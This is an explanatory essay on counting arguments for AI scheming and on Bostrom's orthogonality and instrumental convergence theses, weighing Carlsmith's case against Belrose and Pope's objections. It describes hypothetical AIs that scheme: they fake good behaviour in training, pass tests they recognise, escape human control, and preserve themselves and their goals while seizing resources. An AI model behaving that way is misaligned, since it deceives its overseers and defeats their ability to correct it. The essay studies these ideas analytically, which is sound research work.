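# Objections to counting arguments for AI scheming, applied to orthogonality and instrumental convergence

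## The counting argument for scheming and the two older claims

A counting argument is an inference that the actual outcome will probably have some property because most of the possible outcomes have it. The best-known example in AI safety concerns scheming. A scheming AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, set out an argument for expecting such AIs because a great many possible goals would lead to scheming and comparatively few would not. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that we can't infer anything about the likely outcome from such a count.

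The dispute soon spread to two older claims. The orthogonality thesis is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that a wide range of final goals give reason to pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Critics suspect that fears based on these claims also treat a count of possibilities as if it were a probability. Defenders reply that the claims rest on different premises from the counting argument. Both claims have several versions, only some of which involve counting.

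### How training shapes a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. If the parameters change, the same input produces a different output. Before training the parameters are more or less random, and the outputs are useless. Engineers then run a loop. The computer feeds the network a small batch of examples and works out a single number, the loss, which is larger the further the outputs fall from the wanted ones. It also calculates, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Every parameter then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

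$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient, and η for a small number that sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the batches are drawn at random. A model with more than a trillion parameters might go through over a million such updates, a figure Carlsmith took from an informal conversation with a friend and did not check further.

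Often there is no right answer to copy, for instance when a model plays a game or when people rate its replies. Trainers then use reinforcement learning. The model acts, a program or a person scores the result with a number called the reward, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the network in either procedure. The engineers choose the examples and the scoring, and the parameters are whatever the updates happen to produce.

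A network generalises when it does well on examples it wasn't trained on. It overfits when it does well on the training examples and badly on new ones. Belrose and Pope discuss a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers. A network that adds would get all 992 right, but so would one that stores those answers and produces nonsense for every other pair. Both would have the same score on the training problems, so the score cannot explain why training would produce one and not the other.

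The explanation is the inductive bias of the training method, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Carlsmith mentions some evidence of such a bias. In some experiments, a network reaches zero error on its training data while its error on new data is still high, and further training then lowers the error on new data, even though there are no training errors left to correct. One explanation is that longer training gives the inductive bias more time to act.

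### Carlsmith's counting argument

The difficulty with sums also applies to goals. An AI that behaves well throughout training may do so because it wants what its trainers want, or because good behaviour serves some other goal it has. Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, asks which motive to expect in an AI that pursues goals and understands that it is in training. His argument has four steps.

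1. Models that do not scheme need fairly specific goals in order to earn high reward.
2. Schemers can have any of a very wide range of goals and still earn high reward, provided that scheming is a good way to serve those goals.
3. In this sense there are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith illustrates the first two steps with a model that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. A non-schemer that earns high reward might have one of only a few goals, such as gold coins in the episode, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer might value paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, because with any of these goals it will still collect the coins if it expects to gain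 power by passing its training.

The argument depends heavily on the proviso in the second step, that good behaviour in training is an effective route to later power. On the usual story, this requires that the model's goal survive the rest of training and that the model (or a successor with similar goals) one day get free of human control. Carlsmith doubts that this always holds. He gives an overall probability of about 25 per cent that a somewhat better than human, goal-directed model produced by standard methods would be scheming, well below what the fourth step might lead one to expect.

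The four steps refine a cruder worry, that good goals are hard to hit because they are a narrow target in a wide space. Carlsmith illustrates this worry's well-known flaw with an example he first heard from Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but people still build cars because they do not arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith partly allows for this in his own count, since he grants that training will eliminate every model with low reward and counts only among the models that remain.

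Even so, Carlsmith does not accept the four steps, which he calls the strict counting argument, as they stand. He doubts the move from the third step to the fourth. One way to justify that move is to suppose that SGD is equally likely to pick any individual high-reward model. Another is to apply the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Since nobody knows which models SGD favours, each is treated as equally likely to be the favourite. Both justifications fail if SGD favours one whole class of models over another. Carlsmith compares the problem to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner. There may be ten Chinese restaurants nearby for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is little help in guessing where he ate.

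Carlsmith also works through a toy calculation. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal of the other kind, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates. A hundred steps, a tiny part of a run of a million, would then reduce the candidates by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ and cancel the schemers' advantage. He made up the ratio, and the calculation does not establish that training would use those steps to remove schemers. It does show that an enormous ratio is not a reliable guide by itself, because the outcome also depends on how strongly training selects and in which direction.

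Carlsmith is moved by a weaker version, the hazy counting argument. Its premise is that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, at least if scheming is a good strategy. Its conclusion is that, without some further account of why training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves "substantive weight". The number of goals still matters, but it no longer fixes a probability. Carlsmith contrasts scheming with the idea that a model might game its training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises. That is also possible, but nobody gives it much thought because it depends on one peculiar goal, whereas a great many goals would lead to scheming.

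He calls the hazy argument "unprincipled and informal", and he suspects it may appeal to him partly because he has spent years among people who take scheming seriously. He also admits that "count" is a loose word. The space of possible goals seems to be infinite, and if both sides contain infinitely many goals, "more" has no clear meaning without a measure, a rule that assigns sizes or weights to sets of possibilities. Belrose and Pope hold that their objections defeat the hazy version as well as the strict one.

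### Bostrom's two theses

The older claims are about AI agents in general and don't involve any particular training method. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal", meaning that an agent could in principle combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so an agent can be extremely intelligent in this sense and still have goals that people find pointless or vile.

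The instrumental convergence thesis is about the means to an agent's goals. According to Bostrom, there are several things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and this is true "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He concludes that such things "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He therefore infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would be useful to it.

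Bostrom discusses five such means. An agent has a reason to preserve itself, because it can keep working for its goal if it survives. It also has a reason to protect its goal from change, because if the goal changed, it would stop working for the present one. The other three are greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, which help with most projects. Bostrom credits the basic idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of the "basic drives" of advanced AI systems. Bostrom doesn't list power separately. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) attributes the grouping of these means under that name mostly to later writers.

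An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi illustrates both theses. Under the orthogonality thesis, such an AI could be superintelligent, and its intelligence would not lead it to find the project silly or to care about people. Bostrom adds that it would probably be technically easier to build than an AI that values human welfare. Under instrumental convergence, the AI has a reason to acquire as much matter and energy as it can, because it could use them to build computers that calculate more digits. Human beings might interfere with it, and their bodies and cities consist of usable matter. The AI may cooperate for as long as cooperation yields more digits, but Bostrom writes that "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected more digits from a world without people.

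Bostrom drew a broader conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014). Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes the phrase critics have returned to most often, that the "default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". Gallow fairly adds that Bostrom wrote only of seeing the outlines of an argument for fearing this, and never set the argument out step by step.

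The two theses do not establish that conclusion on their own. Orthogonality allows for an AI that cares only about pi, and instrumental convergence gives a reason to fear such an AI if somebody builds one, but neither implies that anybody will. The conclusion also requires a default-goal premise, which says that without special effort, training will give an AI goals its makers did not intend. Bostrom's remark about technical ease and a passage about random final goals in the 2014 book both support this premise. If the older case for catastrophe contains a counting argument, the obvious places to look for it are this premise and the word "likely" in the instrumental convergence thesis.

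### The order of events

Belrose and Pope published their essay on 27 February 2024. It centres on a parody, an argument of the same form as Carlsmith's with the false conclusion that neural networks never generalise. On 5 March, Turner (2024) used the same parody in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) He drew directly on Belrose and Pope, having read a draft of theirs before writing the piece as a memo for a retreat. He also extended the criticism to instrumental convergence. Turner had earlier proved theorems showing roughly that, for most reward functions, the best course of action tends to keep options open and so to gain power. In the memo, he listed two of his own papers on the subject among the counting arguments he considered irrelevant.

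On 11 March, Belrose (2024) posted *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom*, a recorded discussion with the social psychologist and philosopher Lance Bush. The discussion began with the orthogonality thesis and expanded to the whole argument of *Superintelligence*. Belrose objected that the thesis establishes only a possibility, which people then treat as a probability. Belrose was prouder of this discussion than of the February essay, and it is the fullest link between the critique of scheming and the older literature.

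Academic philosophers were already working on instrumental convergence when Belrose and Pope published their essay. Gallow's paper appeared in *Philosophical Studies* on 6 April 2024, less than six weeks after the essay, but he had begun the work under a 2023 fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, and had circulated a public draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, as part of it. The published paper cites neither Belrose and Pope nor Turner's memo. Gallow asks what a rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random. He briefly raises an objection close to Belrose and Pope's, that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want, but sets it aside for the sake of argument.

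David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, also began developing his objections before 2024. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), a working paper from November 2024, criticises Turner's theorems and others like them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a fuller treatment from June 2026, objects to a "style of counting argument" in Turner's reasoning, which matches the vocabulary of Belrose and Pope. It cites none of the three posts from early 2024. For the distinction between what would help an agent reach its goals and what the agent will actually pursue, it cites Gallow and Thorstad's own blog post from June 2023. Thorstad may have read the 2024 posts without citing them, but the date of his blog post shows that he made this part of his case before they appeared.

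Other philosophers object on grounds that have little to do with counting. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (October 2024), argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Tarsney, by contrast, partly defends the claim that power is useful for most ends. He responds to Gallow and Thorstad, who are sceptical of the claim, and cites Sharadin as a more general sceptic.

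## The indifference and overfitting objections

Belrose and Pope make two objections to the counting argument, and a reader can accept either without the other. First, they object to the principle of indifference as a rule of probability, whatever the subject. Second, they argue that the same form of argument would show that neural networks never generalise, which is false. The difference matters for orthogonality and instrumental convergence. An argument about idealised rational agents involves no training, so it could be open to the first objection even if nothing about neural networks bears on it.

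### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference works for coins and dice, but Belrose and Pope argue that people make dice so that each side comes up a sixth of the time, and that if ordinary coins were unfair, people would toss something else. The principle's success in these cases is therefore no evidence that it works for things nobody has designed to be fair. It also gives wrong answers about dice if we describe the outcomes differently. A falling die turns about three axes, and if every final orientation were equally likely, dice would hardly ever land flat on one side. If we count only two outcomes, that something happens or that it doesn't, then everything has a probability of one half.

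The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a cleaner example in 1889. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle. If somebody picks a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, goes through the three ways to work this out before turning to AI.

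- Pick the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side exactly when the other endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circle, so the probability is 1/3.
- Pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, anywhere from zero to the full radius. The sides of the triangle lie half a radius from the centre, and chords nearer the centre are longer. Half of the possible distances give a longer chord, so the probability is 1/2.
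- Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer than a side when its midpoint lies in a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three calculations are correct. Each spreads probability evenly over a different quantity, and an even spread over midpoints is an uneven spread over distances or endpoints. Neither the phrase "at random" nor the geometry determines which spread to use, and only a fact about how the chord is produced could do so.

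The LessWrong post compares an AI's possible goals to the midpoints of chords. Both are simplified descriptions of something more complicated, and a region that looks large in one description may look small in another, just as Greenland's apparent size depends on the map. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of the possibilities under almost any description, unless someone deliberately built them in. The author replied that this objection was itself a counting argument about counting arguments. The author still thinks counting arguments give some evidence about what an AI will want, contrary to Belrose and Pope's title, but not enough to justify a high probability of disaster.

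Belrose and Pope write that such paradoxes have convinced most philosophers that the principle is simply false. This slightly overstates their evidence, which is a remark by the philosopher Michael Huemer that this is "probably the dominant response". Huemer himself would rather restrict the principle than drop it. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), he proposes that if one variable explains another, we should spread probability evenly over the explaining variable and calculate the other's probabilities from that. Suppose a wheel can stop in six positions and a bell rings in only one of them. The wheel's position explains whether the bell rings, so Huemer's rule gives each position a probability of one sixth, and ringing therefore also has a probability of one sixth. Spreading probability evenly over ringing and silence would instead give ringing a probability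 of one half.

For Bertrand's chord, the answer would then depend on how someone drew the chord. The probability is 1/3 if they spun a pointer twice to choose the endpoints, and 1/4 if they dropped a pin on the disc to mark the midpoint. The rule doesn't help when nobody knows how the chord was drawn, and Huemer offers it only as a partial solution.

Huemer's rule could rescue the count of schemers, which is a count of goals, while the overfitting parody counts outputs. If an AI's goals explain its outputs, the rule might allow equal probabilities for goals but not for outputs, and the two arguments would no longer be parallel. Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they respond to this possibility by attacking goal realism, the idea that goals are real inner causes of behaviour. A shorter answer is that even if goals explain an AI's behaviour, its parameters explain its goals,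 and those parameters come from random starting values and a long series of updates. Huemer's rule would then apply to the starting values, where no principle of indifference is needed because the engineers chose the distribution and know what it is. The difficulty is in working out how training changes that distribution.

In a reply under the essay, Carlsmith agrees that the strict principle of indifference has many problems, but he thinks his critics should say what would replace it. He gives the example of a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. Most of us would put the probability that any particular resident is the murderer near one in a thousand, even though the murderer wasn't chosen at random. The critics' side answered that we should look for whatever evidence there is and reason to the best explanation, which helps little when there is no evidence. But Carlsmith's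 example is also easier than the case he needs it for, because everyone agrees on how to count people and there is no agreed way to say where one goal ends and the next begins.

### The overfitting parody

The overfitting objection does not require rejecting the principle of indifference. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* presents an argument that parallels Carlsmith's four steps.

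1. A network has to compute a fairly specific function in order to do well on new examples.
2. A network that overfits can do almost anything on new examples.
3. In this sense there are "more" networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. So, other things equal, one should expect SGD to select a network that overfits.

Before deep learning, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than training examples was bound to overfit. Belrose and Pope mention a 2006 textbook that illustrates this worry with polynomial curves. If enough terms are allowed, infinitely many polynomials pass exactly through any ten data points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting an eleventh.

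The addition problem makes the count definite. Each number runs from 0 to 9,999, so each of the 100 million pairs has one of 19,999 possible sums. A function, for this purpose, is a complete table with one answer for each pair. The 992 training problems fix 992 entries of the table. Each of the other 99,999,008 entries could hold any of the 19,999 sums, so the number of functions with a perfect training score is

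$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}\approx 2.75\times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

Only one of these functions is addition. A function drawn uniformly at random from the whole set would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each unseen sum right, so it would get about 5,000 right out of nearly 100 million. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate what share of the functions get more than half of the unseen sums right, but their software rounded the result to zero. A rough estimate of the share is one in a number with 185 million digits. If training picked evenly among the functions that fit its data, nobody would ever see a network learn to add. But Caballero and colleagues, who published the experiment in 2022, found that networks did generalise to sums outside the training set.

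The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, most of them bad on new examples. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never worse, provided that engineers adjust the starting values and step sizes to suit the width. They also cite John Miller and colleagues as finding that performance in training is an excellent guide to performance on new data. A commenter pointed out that the study's main comparison seems to be between two kinds of new data, so the study is weaker support than the addition problem.

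Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so the count cannot exclude these functions as unrepresentable. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training such networks on purpose. They added a term to the loss that rewarded the network for doing poorly on a set of examples outside the training data. These "poisoned" networks still had near-perfect accuracy on the training data, but their accuracy on a further set of test examples was below 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 98.5 per cent for ordinary training. Their parameters were also quite close to those that ordinary training passes through, so bad solutions are nearby, but gradient descent does not reach them unless somebody changes the loss.

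Carlsmith's argument counts only models that earn high reward, and the parody counts only networks that score well in training. A defender therefore can't answer the parody by saying that training removes bad candidates, since the overfitting networks it counts all score well. The faulty step is inferring that training will probably produce one kind of candidate because there are more of that kind, and Carlsmith's strict argument contains the same step.

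A similar problem came up in philosophy before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Here, I solve the problem of induction for you*, a plain-language account of his 2009 paper, Huemer asks why meeting only mean honey badgers should lead anyone to expect the next one to be mean. The question is harder to answer if we assign every possibility equal probability. In a 2018 blog post, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If each of the others could be black or white, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to colour them, and only one makes every raven black. If all these ways are equally likely, the chance that every raven is black is about 1 in 8 × 10²⁷⁰, and the next raven is as likely to be white as if we had never seen any. Schwarz concludes that a plausible version of the principle of indifference must not get in the way of learning from experience, so we have to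 be careful about what we treat as equally likely. He doesn't conclude that we should abandon the principle.

### Functions, programs and parameters

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar point in defence of counting. He agrees that a count of functions fails, but says nobody should be counting functions. Many different programs compute the same function, and so do many settings of a network's parameters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet explains that from any setting of the parameters, one can move in some directions without changing what the network does. If some functions have far more settings than others, picking settings uniformly at random will pick those functions far more often.

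Hubinger's example is a set of points that lie on a straight line. There are a vast number of ways to memorise the points, since a memoriser can give any output elsewhere. There are also a great many ways to write a program for the line, even though there seems to be only one way to learn it. Anyone can take the shortest such program and pad it with text that does nothing.

A commenter gave a numerical example. Suppose a network amounts to a one-megabyte program, or 8 million bits. Storing the training answers in a table might take half of those bits. The other 4 million can be anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 programs that use the table. A simple rule might take only a kilobyte, which leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so programs that use the rule outnumber programs that use the table by a factor of 2^3,992,000. A count of programs therefore favours generalisation, even if every program is equally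 likely.

The same commenter pointed out that a program could follow the sensible rule during training and do something else afterwards, as a schemer would. The program would need extra bits to test whether it was in training. If there is a simple way to tell training from everything else, the test needs few bits, and the count does little to rule out such a program.

Hubinger usually reasons about programs whose bits come from tosses of a fair coin. Each extra bit halves a program's probability, so short programs get far more weight than long ones. Belrose replied that this is a substantial assumption about what is likely rather than a form of indifference, and that what is true of such programs need not hold for neural networks. Hubinger answered that he was using the mathematics to expose a mistake in the parody, not as an accurate model of a network. He seems to be right about that mistake,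 because the failure of a count over functions doesn't show that every count fails.

It also doesn't supply a count in favour of scheming. In a talk, Hubinger compared three kinds of well-behaved model to Christ, who wants what God wants; Martin Luther, who follows the Bible; and Blaise Pascal, who behaves well out of calculation. He said there was essentially only one Christ and more than one Luther. A critic asked how this could be a count of parameter settings, since any behaviour has countless settings. Hubinger replied that he had been explaining the idea at a very high level. He said he would happily count over real networks' parameters, but that nobody understands that space well enough to do so effectively.

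Turner thinks a repaired argument would have to say how much of parameter space leads to scheming and how much doesn't, and that this is much harder than counting functions. Belrose makes the demand more precise. Saying there are "lots of ways" for a network to have some property means that networks with the property have a large measure, and this becomes "an empirical claim that we can actually debate" once someone specifies the measure. Belrose proposes the distribution over functions that comes from a network's random starting values. For some types of network, this distribution favours functions whose outputs change slowly as the inputs change. Belrose thinks that counts against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in training. Hubinger liked this sort of count but thought it would be hard to connect such low-level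 facts to anything like deception. Neither Belrose nor Hubinger carried out the count.

### Measuring shares of parameter space

Researchers have made such measurements for simpler properties than scheming. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023; journal version 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues chose a task small enough to study almost completely. Each function maps seven yes-or-no values to one yes-or-no output, so there are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly. A learner that picked evenly among those did no better than guessing on the test half, as one would expect from the parody. The trained networks did much better, at least when the function they had to learn was simple.

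To see why, the researchers set a network's parameters at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function each setting produced. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a compression method could shorten the list of its outputs. Complex functions are much more numerous, and their number roughly doubles with each extra unit of K. But the probability that a random network computes any particular function roughly halves with each extra unit. For each level of complexity as a whole, the two effects cancel:

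$$\underbrace{2^{K}}_{\text{number of functions}}\times\underbrace{2^{-K}}_{\text{probability of each}}\approx\text{constant}$$

A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, even though the vast majority of functions are complex. The training data can then rule out most of the networks that don't fit, without leaving almost entirely complex ones.

The researchers could also weaken this bias by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were then still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so much more numerous that the trained networks overfitted. The number of possibilities therefore matters, and pointing out that training has some bias the other way does not answer a counting argument. Both sides need to measure whether the bias is strong enough to outweigh the count.

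All this concerns networks with random parameters, and training might not find functions in the same proportions. Mingard and other colleagues examined this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different starting values, stopped each when it first reached a perfect training score, and counted how often each function came up. They report that the frequencies roughly matched those from drawing parameters at random and keeping only the networks that fit the data. So the share of parameter space that a function takes up is a fair guide to how often training finds it, at least on tasks like these.

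Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, extended the method to larger networks, including the small language model Pythia 31M. Drawing parameters at random would almost never produce a trained language model, so they started from the trained parameters and measured how far they could move in many directions before the network's outputs changed by more than a small fixed amount. They used these distances to estimate the size of the region in which the network behaves almost the same, and used the distribution of starting values to convert that size into a probability. For Pythia 31M, the estimated probability was about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, which they compare to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

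Training still reached that region, so a tiny share of the whole space is no reason to expect training to miss. This answers the crude worry that good goals are a narrow target. How the shares compare among networks that do equally well in training may matter. Scherlis and Belrose made that comparison with an image classifier of 3.4 million parameters, which they trained once in the ordinary way and once with a poisoned loss like Goldstein's. The poisoned network was in the larger region earlier in training but ended up in the smaller one. The order switched at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on ordinary new images and the loss on the images used for poisoning also diverged sharply. Their explanation is that the poisoned loss at first only slowed the network's learning, and that the region shrank further once the network began to overfit.

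This fits the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise mainly because good solutions take up more of parameter space and training finds solutions roughly in proportion to their volume. The authors think the strongest form, on which training samples in exact proportion to volume, is probably false, and they want more research before anyone accepts a weaker form. They also don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes, which the simplest version of their method usually underestimates by millions of orders of magnitude.

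Above all, a poisoned network is an overfitter, not a schemer. Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates might eventually help to detect scheming, but they report none for it. Knowing the share of starting values from which training leads to a schemer would settle the argument. They suggest measuring such shares, for trained behaviour in general, as future work.

### How much one failed prediction matters

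Carlsmith answers the parody by granting that his hazy reasoning would have led him to give real weight to overfitting, had he known nothing about how networks behave in practice. He thinks that would have been reasonable, because a person who tries to stay open-minded will often give substantial probability to things that turn out false. This answer doesn't depend on parameters or programs. He extends his example about Bob's dinner by supposing that the town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and that we learn Bob went golfing last week. Anyone who had guessed the cinema would have been wrong, but Carlsmith doesn't see why that should much change our guess about which restaurant Bob chose.

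This has some force as a defence of the hazy argument, but less as a defence of the strict one. The guess about the cinema relied on odds of ten to one, and things with those odds against them happen all the time. The count of functions gave odds with many millions of digits against something that networks do routinely. It would be strange to keep trusting the method after an error that large. Carlsmith can agree, because he never endorsed the strict argument, but he then needs another reason to think that the "lots of ways" to be a schemer are likely.

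Carlsmith suggests a more useful lesson from the parody's failure. If networks don't overfit, training must favour networks with some feature, and we can ask whether schemers have it. If the feature is behaving alike on old and new examples, a schemer may well have it, since it pursues the same goal throughout. If the feature is simplicity, schemers might even have an advantage, because a schemer can have almost any simple goal. Carlsmith doubts that this would be decisive, because scheming takes extra reasoning and he thinks that disadvantage matters more. Belrose and Pope believe that the known biases of networks point against scheming, and they put its probability at perhaps 0.1 per cent. The parody's failure can't justify so low a figure by itself, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers. Confidence that they won't appear has to come from evidence about what training favours.

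Other commenters questioned how similar overfitting and scheming are. One argued that networks avoid overfitting because researchers spent years finding techniques that prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. The work on small functions partly supports this. Networks with no special protection against overfitting had a strong bias towards simple functions, but a poor choice of starting values was enough to make them overfit. Another commenter objected to Belrose and Pope's statement that deep learning favours networks that "generalize the way humans want", arguing that the biases have nothing to do with what people want. On this view, engineers have become good at guessing how a network will generalise, and when they guess wrong they collect different data and try again.

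That cycle works only if engineers can see the failure. Overfitting shows up as soon as a network is tested on new examples, but a schemer would do well on any test it recognised as one. The success of deep learning is therefore better evidence that engineers can correct ordinary generalisation errors than that they could correct scheming.

### Four questions for other arguments

The replies narrow both objections without removing them. Before applying either to another argument, one needs to know four things.

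1. Does the argument infer a probability from a number of possibilities? A claim that something is possible, or that some means would be useful, may involve no such inference. In that case neither objection applies, however large the numbers that come up along the way.

2. Over what space does it count? Almost every function that fits the addition data fails at addition, yet most of the programs that fit a set of data may follow a simple rule. An argument that speaks of "most goals" or "most minds" needs a measure, and some reason to think that the measure has to do with how the goals or minds come about.

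3. Does training select within that space? The author of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* gives the example of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of those organisms would have legs, but it is not that hard for a selection process to produce legs. If something selects among the possibilities, the count can mislead badly unless we also know how strong the selection is and which way it pushes.

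4. Have predictions of this kind already failed? The count of functions did, and by an enormous margin. How much that should worry the defender of another argument depends on whether it counts the same sort of thing and concerns the same sort of process. An argument about what gradient descent will produce is much closer to the failed case than an argument about what a rational agent would choose.

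## Orthogonality as a claim about what is possible

People have understood Bostrom's orthogonality thesis in at least three ways. On the existence reading, a highly intelligent agent with more or less any final goal could exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky also defends a strong form, on which such an agent doesn't need to be any more complicated or inefficient than its goal requires. On the equal-likelihood reading, an AI's intelligence is no evidence about its goals, and any goal is about as likely as any other.

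Only the equal-likelihood reading is about probability. On the Alignment Forum, Jessica Taylor traces the confusion to Bostrom's words "could in principle". An agent may exist, in the mathematical sense, for every combination of intelligence and goal, even if some combinations are much more natural and likely than others.

Bostrom presents the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible, though he says so mostly in a footnote. There he writes that the thesis makes almost any combination of intelligence and final goals "logically possible", and that it may still be hard in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. But in the main text he also mentions "the independence of intelligence and final goals" and describes the two as axes at right angles on a graph. Statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean uncorrelated, so it is easy to see why readers took the thesis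 as a claim about likelihood. Bostrom can't have believed that an actual AI's goal is like a random draw, because he explains in the same paper how one might predict it. If the designers are competent, the AI will probably have the goal they chose, and if they copied a human brain, it may have that person's motives.

### Whether such agents could exist

The most detailed defence of the existence reading is *General Purpose Intelligence*, by Armstrong, who was Bostrom's colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe couldn't function at all. He sets such goals aside. To argue that the rest are possible, he describes how one might get an agent that has them.

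Suppose an ideal agent with unlimited computing power has some goal G. Mathematicians have defined agents of roughly this kind, which work with any reward signal, although nobody could build one. If this agent had to design an AI that could run in our world and would serve G, it would presumably design a very capable one. Anyone who says that no efficient agent with goal G can exist has to say that even this designer would fail. They also have to say that a human society would fail, even if it badly wanted to succeed and had a million years and enormous resources.

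Another construction starts with an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions. Armstrong connects it to an AI of human ability that has goal G. The lesser AI asks the oracle what would happen if it took each available action, then takes the one that best serves G. Together they amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that this could work must deny that anybody could build an oracle, or hold that the oracle would stop predicting well when a system with the wrong goal used it.

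Armstrong's arguments here rely on the assumption that one part of a system can make predictions while another part decides what to do with them, rather than on counting. This assumption seems plausible for a question-answering machine. For AIs that people could actually build, Armstrong says that his arguments make the thesis more likely but don't prove it.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopaedia article that sets out Yudkowsky's version of the thesis, contains a counting argument. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that at least one mind has a certain property has that many chances to be true, and a claim that no mind has it has as many chances to be false. The article admits that one could argue in the same way that some possible mind believes 2 + 2 = 5.

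Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, gave a sharper parody, comparing the counting argument to the claim that some whole number must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many whole numbers. None does, because a theorem rules it out. Geraschenko thought a theorem might also show that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals. Yudkowsky agreed that the count alone would prove too much. For example, it would support the possibility of powerful agents with circular preferences, which prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He kept the argument because it helps people stop asking what "AI" will want, as if all AIs belonged to one species.

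Geraschenko used the same method in this exchange as Belrose and Pope did in their overfitting parody eight years later, testing an argument on a case where we know the answer. But Yudkowsky concludes from the size of mind space only that at least one possible mind wants paperclips, whereas the strict argument for scheming has the much stronger conclusion that the AI we actually get will probably be a schemer. One could fairly object that the mind-space argument, taken alone, relies on the principle of indifference in its talk of "chances", but this objection doesn't affect Armstrong's constructions. The overfitting objection doesn't apply to the existence reading, which requires no assumption about what training will produce.

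### How a possibility becomes a probability

Armstrong's paper also shows how easily a writer can shift from one reading to another. In the abstract, he describes Bostrom's idea as the claim that goals and intelligence "are independent of each other", but says he will defend a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. For AIs that people could build, he then moves to a "still weaker thesis", that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

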